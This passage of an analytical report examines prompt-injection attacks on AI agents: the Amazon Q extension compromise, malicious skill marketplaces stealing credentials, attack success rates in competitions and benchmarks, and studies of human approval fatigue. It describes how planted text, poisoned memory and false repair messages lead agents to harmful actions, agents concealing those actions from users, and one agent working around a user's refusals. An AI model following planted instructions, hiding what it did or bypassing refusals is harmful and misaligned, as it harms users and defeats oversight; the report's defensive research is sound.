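Google searched for well-known phrases, so its results probably describe crude attempts better than careful ones. A false repair like the one Tenet demonstrated reads like ordinary technical advice and might contain none of those phrases. The search also left out most social media and anything behind a login.

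The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 came closer to causing damage, because the malicious code arrived inside an official product. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension to their code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an intruder obtained an access token with excessive permissions and added malicious code to the extension's public source. Amazon's automated process then included that code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

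The added code ran when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon's own agent, but a syntax error made that call fail, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing on its customers' systems, withdrew that version of the extension and released a corrected one.

People usually cite this incident as an attempt to have an agent destroy its users' data. Neither AWS nor NVD describes what the agent would have been told to do, so the official record is better evidence of the intrusion and its failure than of the intended damage. Users escaped harm because the intruder made a mistake. Advice to install only trusted software would not have protected them, because they got the extension from Amazon.

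### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

The strongest evidence of actual harm comes from the marketplaces where people download skills. In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent. It disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. Within days, another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Li and colleagues report that the skills installed information-stealing programs and directed agents to find and send off passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

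Zenity Labs reported a second campaign, which ran on a different marketplace throughout July 2026. It targeted software developers, whose computers often hold keys to their employers' systems, and reached more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed the malicious listings within twelve hours of learning about them. Copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had already installed the skill, because there is no way to withdraw a skill from everyone who has it.

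The 1.7 million figure counts installations, not victims. Li and colleagues list inflated popularity among the campaign's methods, so some of the installations may have been fake, and one automated system can install the same package many times. They describe the campaign as harvesting credentials, which is closer to a confirmed loss than any of the payment traps, but they don't say how many people or companies lost something.

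Other counts cover a wider range of material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools in public repositories, and tens of thousands of suspicious ones. An audit of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, found at least one security weakness in 26.1%. That figure measures exposure, since a careless author can leave a weakness without intending harm. Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about one in eight, took instructions from outside sources that might later change.

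Air Security also tested whether people would install a malicious skill, which Cherny's demonstration had left open. In June 2026 its researchers published one through ordinary channels, advertised it to designers and marketers, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill contained nothing malicious when reviewers examined it, and every security scanner passed it. This test falls between the grades in the table, because researchers ran the attack, but on other people's agents. Together with Cherny's result, it suggests that criminals could spread ransomware through skills, though the two large criminal campaigns stole credentials instead.

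### Criminal tools for sale

In *Notes from Underground*, the email-security company Proofpoint says it thinks criminals have been slow to attack agents because they have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people directly still works so well. It also observes that most reporting on indirect prompt injection has come from research and speculation rather than from real-world attacks.

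Proofpoint expects this to change because it has found criminals selling tools that plant instructions in emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) drew wider attention to the trade in August. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process one of the examples as its author intended. Advertisements on criminal forums are also little evidence that a product works. Still, buyers would no longer need to know how to write planted instructions, and at that price they could afford to try them on many targets.

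### Why a loss might go unrecorded

The best-known ransomware cases involving AI in 2026 don't show that hidden instructions to an agent have delivered ransomware in a real attack. *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (Riley, 2026) and *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) both cover JadePuffer, where the agent worked for the attacker. The agent also worked for the attacker in the attack on European schools that Baciu investigated. Li and colleagues list the MedusaLocker demonstration under "Real-World Incidents" and write of users who approved the skill, although the encryption took place in Cato's test environment. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that deceived agents have already caused several ransomware losses.

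There could also be real losses that nobody has traced to an agent. An investigator can often tell which program encrypted a computer and which account started it. If a deceived agent started the program, the account would be the user's own, and it might look like an employee had run a malicious download. Records of which program launched which can show that an agent was involved, as they did in Pandex's experiment with unregistered packages, but only if the company keeps them and someone checks.

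Even then, the investigator would need to know what the agent had read. The agent's record of its work may be among the encrypted files, and the attacker may have changed or removed the planted text. In a February 2026 test, Mitiga Labs used a skill to copy a developer's entire codebase, and the audit log was empty afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that fuller logs would not be enough, because each action looks ordinary unless the investigator knows what the skill was supposed to do.

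A delay between the theft and the attack can also hide the connection. A malicious skill might steal an employee's password in July, and a ransomware group might buy the password and use it in October. The victim would probably record stolen credentials as the cause, which would be correct but incomplete. It is unknown whether this has happened after either marketplace campaign, but both collected the kind of access that a ransomware group could use.

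Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A company may not want to publish how an intruder got in, and an employee who approved the harmful action may not volunteer that an agent recommended it. In a case like CloudSEK's, the employee would have run the command themselves and might not remember that the advice came from a summary.

A few cases could go unnoticed for these reasons, but that doesn't make it likely that there have been many. Security companies have searched hard for attacks on agents, and the first to document a real ransomware loss of this kind would get a lot of publicity. They have found and published criminal campaigns that used skills to steal credentials, so they can detect at least some attacks through agents. The lack of a confirmed ransomware case therefore probably means that such losses have been rare so far, and perhaps that there have been none. It is much weaker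 evidence about the coming year, because the marketplace campaigns have already put criminals' programs on users' computers, and those programs could encrypt files as easily as they copied passwords.

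## How often do current agents follow planted instructions?

There are too few real losses to calculate a rate, but researchers have tried to deceive agents hundreds of thousands of times in tests. Their published success rates range from zero to well over half. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests rather than between the agents, and the same model can have rates near both ends of the range in different tests.

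### What the rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's harmful action. Every attempt includes planted text, so the rate doesn't reflect how likely an agent is to encounter such text in ordinary use. Testers also usually let the agent act without asking a person, so the rate usually doesn't measure whether human approval would have stopped the action.

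Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, or 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The measured rate grew more slowly, presumably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those mostly fail. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for 100 attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

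How often an agent follows planted instructions also depends on its tools, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

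Testers also have to decide what counts as harm. An agent that opens an attacker's link has followed an instruction, but its user may have lost nothing. The rate at which agents follow planted instructions depends partly on how hard the attackers worked, since a phrase copied from a forum is much easier to resist than text that a specialist has revised for a week.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants of every skill level. They made 271,588 different attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

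The organisers wrote 18 scenarios for agents that called tools for jobs such as shopping, finance and home automation, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operated a computer through its screen, making 41 in total. In each scenario, the user asked for something ordinary, and the attacker controlled one piece of what the agent would read. For example, a user might ask which emails were urgent, and the attacker would try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

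An attack generally counted as successful only if it made the agent take the harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply, though nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, even if a full record of the agent's actions is available.

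Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, but at very different rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Kimi K2 had 4.8%. The Claude models had 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did much better than most. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw the models only under random names.

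Even the 0.5% is less reassuring than it seems, because at least one attack on Opus 4.5 worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a pilot). Participants also succeeded at a fairly steady rate throughout, with no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all the models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

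Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents (2.51%), followed by agents that use a screen (3.13%) and agents that call tools (4.82%). This is mildly good news about ransomware, because coding agents are the ones that routinely download and run programs. But Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding scenarios, which they based on records of real coding sessions, resembled the models' safety training. If so, the same agents might do worse on less familiar work.

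### How the scoring rules affect the result

The measured success rate also depends on which attempts testers count. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit for judging only the attempts that seemed to have worked. The researchers divided the successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across all the models. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

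The concealment rule also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed that check in only 24% of such cases, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its published rate. The rates before the concealment check are more relevant for ransomware, because files are just as unusable if the agent mentions what it did. Concealment matters more when an attacker wants to steal passwords and keep using them.

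Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attempt. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they wanted, whereas a stranger planting text on a website would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models.

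"Upper bound" describes the attackers' knowledge better than their skill, because the average success rate includes every clumsy attempt, while a criminal can keep reusing the one text that works. The researchers came closer to this situation when they reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. These attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. They also succeeded 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

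Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked widely on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. The results for every other model can therefore depend on which model testers use to develop their attacks.

### Trajectory Labs' evaluation

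A July 2026 evaluation tested later models inside the two best-known coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run it, and published the results in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used the results to support making an automatic reviewer the default for most of its individual and team customers. The reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, though it did not have access to the scenarios.

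Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, making 720 attempts on each model in each mode. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible actions that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

| Model | Attack success rate with automatic reviewer | Without automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
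| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Converted into counts, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol are 42 successful attacks with OpenAI's own reviewer and 137 without it. The Claude average corresponds to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models without a reviewer did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one, so most of the gap between the companies comes from the models rather than the reviewers. The evaluation also provides almost no evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer stops planted instructions, because there were only about two successful attacks for it to stop.

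The attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that was not among the four tested. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might be expected to work best on other Claude models, which makes the zeros more impressive. But Anthropic's newer models may also have become resistant to whatever worked on older ones. None of the attacks were tuned on the models in the table, whereas a determined attacker could test and revise a text on the current version of a model before planting it.

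The evaluation also left out some safeguards. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions were not tested. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, so including those protections might have improved its figures more. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results were published. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did run at its highest reasoning setting.

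### What zero successes can rule out

Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds is (1 − *p*)^720, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. A model that followed planted instructions in one of every 250 encounters on average could therefore have produced this result by chance.

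Even this limit is too low, because the attempts were not independent. They were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and an agent that resists a text once will often resist it again. If all ten repetitions of a scenario always had the same result, the evaluation would amount to 72 attempts, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 4%. The right limit is between 0.4% and 4%, and the published totals alone can't narrow it further. Any such limit also applies only to attacks like those in the evaluation.

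Other tests suggest that the rate for these models isn't zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that in Gray Swan's general test the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The previous version, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% in the same test.

### Why RedClaw-Bench gives higher rates

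*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write attacks, along with the files and websites needed to run them. Its benchmark, RedClaw-Bench, contains 330 of the resulting cases. On ordinary planted instructions, attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex running GPT-5.4 and 16.7% of the time against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

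These percentages come from only 30 cases for each agent, with seven successful attacks against Codex and five against Claude Code. With so few cases, the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be from about 10% to 42% for Codex and from about 6% to 35% for Claude Code. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark also contains only attacks that had already succeeded against a test agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose that model partly because it combined high capability with weaker safety training. RedClaw-Bench is therefore more like the competition's rerun of successful attacks than the competition itself.

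| Test | Source of the attacks | What counted as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Participants of mixed skill, counting every attempt | Usually the harmful action and its concealment | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| Trajectory Labs | Attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 | Irreversible harm to the user | 0% to 19.03%, by model and mode |
| RedClaw-Bench, ordinary cases | A language model, keeping only attacks that had worked on a test agent | The harmful action alone | 16.7% and 23.3% |

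The models also differ. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are older than the models Trajectory Labs tested, so the 16.7% for Claude Code does not contradict the zeros. Several tests included Sonnet 4.5, which allows a comparison on the same model. Attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time on two older benchmarks that Li, Hu and colleagues ran, 1.0% of the time in the competition, and 16.7% of the time on the ordinary cases in RedClaw-Bench.

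Li, Hu and colleagues consider the older benchmarks outdated because current models easily resist the attacks in them. That seems right, but discarding failed attacks almost guarantees that a benchmark will report high success rates. The more realistic test depends on the attacker. RedClaw-Bench may better represent the attacks of a careful criminal who tries out a text before planting it, while the competition may be closer to the mixture of jokes, experiments and serious attempts that Google found on the web.

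A low rate can also reflect an agent that gets little done, since an agent that abandons a task halfway may never reach the planted text. While under attack, Claude Code completed 36.7% of users' legitimate tasks in the ordinary cases, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

The other 300 cases in RedClaw-Bench concern instructions that outlast a single task. Half test whether outside text can make an agent store a malicious instruction in its own memory, guidance files or skills. The other half start with the instruction already stored and test whether the agent later acts on it. Codex failed 65% of the cases it faced in each half. Claude Code failed 26.7% in the first half and 21.7% in the second. These rates are consistent with Forever Security's experience of a malicious guidance file. But the rates for the second half apply only when an attacker has already got text into a trusted place.

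Tenet Security's 85% rate for false error reports is even harder to compare with these figures because the published accounts omit the number of attempts.

### Figures for newer models

Developers also publish their own results, but the most prominent number often doesn't measure resistance to planted instructions. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a German consultancy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. Indirect attacks, which come through documents and other outside content, succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, while 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

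OpenAI's own tests also gave a lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol than the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks, against 5.83% and 19.03% in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. The tests used different attacks and environments, which could produce a gap of this size without any bias, though each company's interests may also have contributed. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

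The competition, Trajectory Labs' evaluation and RedClaw-Bench all predate or omit the strongest models of December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows that an older rate can become misleading within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2, which includes a section on prompt injection in agents. A system card's figures can show whether a model improved on its predecessor in the same test, but they can't safely be ranked against a competitor's figures from another test.

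### From one encounter to a thousand

Even a very low rate can lead to harm if an agent encounters planted instructions often enough. The Claude models without a reviewer carried out the harmful action in an average of 0.09% of encounters. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful attack in 1,000 independent encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1,000, or about 59%.

The 59% chance of at least one success in 1,000 encounters is much less precise than it looks, because the 0.09% success rate behind it is based on about two successes. Two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.01% to 0.33%, which would put the chance anywhere from about 11% to 96%.

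An encounter here means an agent reading text that was planted to attack it and is as good as the attacks in the evaluation. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents may process thousands of outside items a day, but nearly all are harmless. A single developer might take years to reach 1,000 encounters, or never reach that number. An attacker can reach it much faster by putting one text where 1,000 people's agents will read it, and needs only one of those agents to follow the instructions.

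But those 1,000 encounters would not be independent, because many of the agents would be running the same model and reading the same words. In the competition, when the researchers repeated an attack that had once beaten a Claude or GPT model, it beat the same model again at least half the time. Successes would therefore tend to cluster. Most planted texts might fail against every agent that read them, and an occasional one might succeed against hundreds. The average could still be 0.09%, but a long period without losses would be weak evidence that the next text would fail too.

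## Why do people approve dangerous actions?

Most of those attack success rates describe unsupervised agents. In ordinary use, how often approval prompts stop a deceived agent depends on the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful proposed actions that human reviewers approve. The available evidence suggests that this rate is high and that laziness explains only a small part of it.

A developer working with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for something harmless, such as running a test. Refusing holds up the work, and reading the command carefully almost never turns up anything wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a developer who approved everything unread would be right 999 times out of 1,000 and would finish sooner than a careful colleague. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes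 from answering many prompts like these. The name is slightly misleading, because the person need not be tired and may instead have learned from experience that reading the prompts isn't worth the effort.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and researchers documented it in computer security long before people used agents. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people's responses to permission warnings for three weeks. Users heeded the warnings substantially less over time, although the decline was much smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. It also reports that people who often see browser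 warnings about insecure connections pay them less attention. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who are used to harmless notifications may also respond less to security warnings that look similar, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Approval prompts are an extreme case of this similarity, since harmless and dangerous requests usually appear in the same box with the same buttons, and only the text differs.

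### The 1,053-person experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it would not run the dangerous command.

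Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring their approval as a second check would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

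The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they were already in the habit of approving commands from earlier work, did not recognise the danger, or saw no reason to care. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers saw it late. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

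Some testers may have had sensible reasons to approve. The files were not theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and the vendor was presumably paying them to complete the tasks rather than to protect the machine. A developer with a year's work on the computer might check more carefully before approving. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and developers at work have deadlines that the testers did not. It is hard to know which effect is larger. The testers' background is also a little unclear. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a chart from the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, describes them as developers.

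Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure for human reviewers, because the experiment was its most striking argument for making the automatic reviewer the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands. It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell careful refusals from occasional arbitrary ones. As a rough comparison, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. The testers' refusal rate of 17% early in the session suggests that some were reading the prompts, but the rate of 5% late in the session suggests that hardly any still were.

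The 13.6% refusal rate probably does not apply exactly to developers working on their own code. But even if they refused four times as often, nearly half of the dangerous commands would still run, so approval prompts would not be a dependable defence.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the records and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary sessions, since the sample contained only flagged ones. Still, the result suggests that harmful actions also get past people who are working on their own projects.

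### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. The experiment makes this plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe.

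Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless prompts that users approve, and *u* the unsafe approval rate, or the share of harmful prompts that users approve. The overall approval rate is then (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *u*. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and users approve 97% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate would be 96.9% if they stopped every harmful action and 97.0% if they stopped none. The overall rate is therefore almost useless for estimating the unsafe approval rate, which is the number that matters for security.

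The share of approval prompts that are for harmful actions is unknown but probably small. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by agents that the company's customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and many of those were probably actions the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer.

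Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. They are evidently willing to refuse when they see something they dislike. Plans may also be easier to judge because they appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work as a whole. But the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure carelessness either, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger, whereas a request to run the tests may have only one sensible answer.

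### Turning the prompts off

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting at least some shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer, run without a prompt. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Its wording doesn't make entirely clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

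Sixty-two percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A user who permanently allows an agent to run Python programs is probably thinking of the scripts they run every day, but the rule also covers a script that a stranger published that morning. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, describe permanent permission as the most common response to approval fatigue in commercial products, and the worst for long-term security. Each permanent permission adds to what the agent may do without asking. The agent no longer asks about actions the rule covers, so their unsafe approval rate is in effect 100%, however alert the user is.

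*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. For example, one person turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The reports can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely post about a prompt they refused in time. Only 21 of the 290 involved planted instructions, but an attacker would benefit from the same settings.

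In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, and if the prompt names the script without showing what it does, even an alert and suspicious user has little information to judge it by. Some people approve dangerous actions because the prompt shows them nothing wrong, so the problem is the prompt's design rather than their attention.

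Users also skip more approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that many experienced users now step in when needed instead of approving each step, so skipping prompts does not necessarily mean they have given up oversight.

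This may be a reasonable way to supervise ordinary work, but it is weaker protection against an attack. According to Claude's classification of the interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user can interrupt for these reasons without watching for danger. Interrupting also helps only if there is time, and the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files by mistake took less than two minutes.

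### How developers judge a request

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. One interviewee said having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

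Most respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at requests they did not expect (64%). Nearly all (98%) are more willing to let an agent read files than change them, and 67% are less willing to approve an action that doesn't fit the task.

These are sensible ways to catch an honest agent's mistakes, but an attacker can get around them. A false repair like the one Tenet Security demonstrated fits the task, and a developer who has asked for a repair expects the agent to install something. Some interviewees were wary of package installations, so the request might still attract attention. Being relaxed about read-only access is also risky, because an agent can encounter planted instructions in what it reads.

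Agents often look for an alternative when a user refuses a request. This can be useful, but a user who finds that refusing changes little may have less reason to read the next prompt. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues warn agent developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since those approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from past approvals could automatically allow actions that its user had been too busy to read.

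The study relies on what people say about themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on permissions may care more about permissions than most people do. Almost half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous request. These were different people in different settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat the survey answers with caution.

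### Rules that postpone the decision

If people tire of constant prompts, it might help to let them decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which included emails and a trip to the airport. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

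One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participant. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Approval method | Participants | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
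|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model allows some actions, person decides on the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). The gap with the middle group was smaller and less certain.

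Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they often said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the agent should never do.

Approval fatigue does not explain this well. People who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than people who decided on every action, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions they were asked about (67% versus 40%). These percentages are not fully comparable, because someone who chose "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action. But people with their own rules also blocked a smaller share of actions, even counting automatic refusals. The study took only about 11 minutes, which is hardly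 long enough to cause fatigue. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, though Yan's design cannot test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control did not reliably indicate how much they had blocked.

Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who received the request let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nothing real was at stake, and none of the actions was an attack. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, although the result was similar without them. The study supports the idea that people defer decisions and then tend to agree, but it is weaker evidence of how many would approve ransomware.

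### Checking without finding the fault

People may approve dangerous actions even when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded physiological signals. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but did not meet all the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

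Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But in 23 cases these extra checks were too general to be much use, and in 5 they concerned a plausible risk other than the actual defect. In another 5, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

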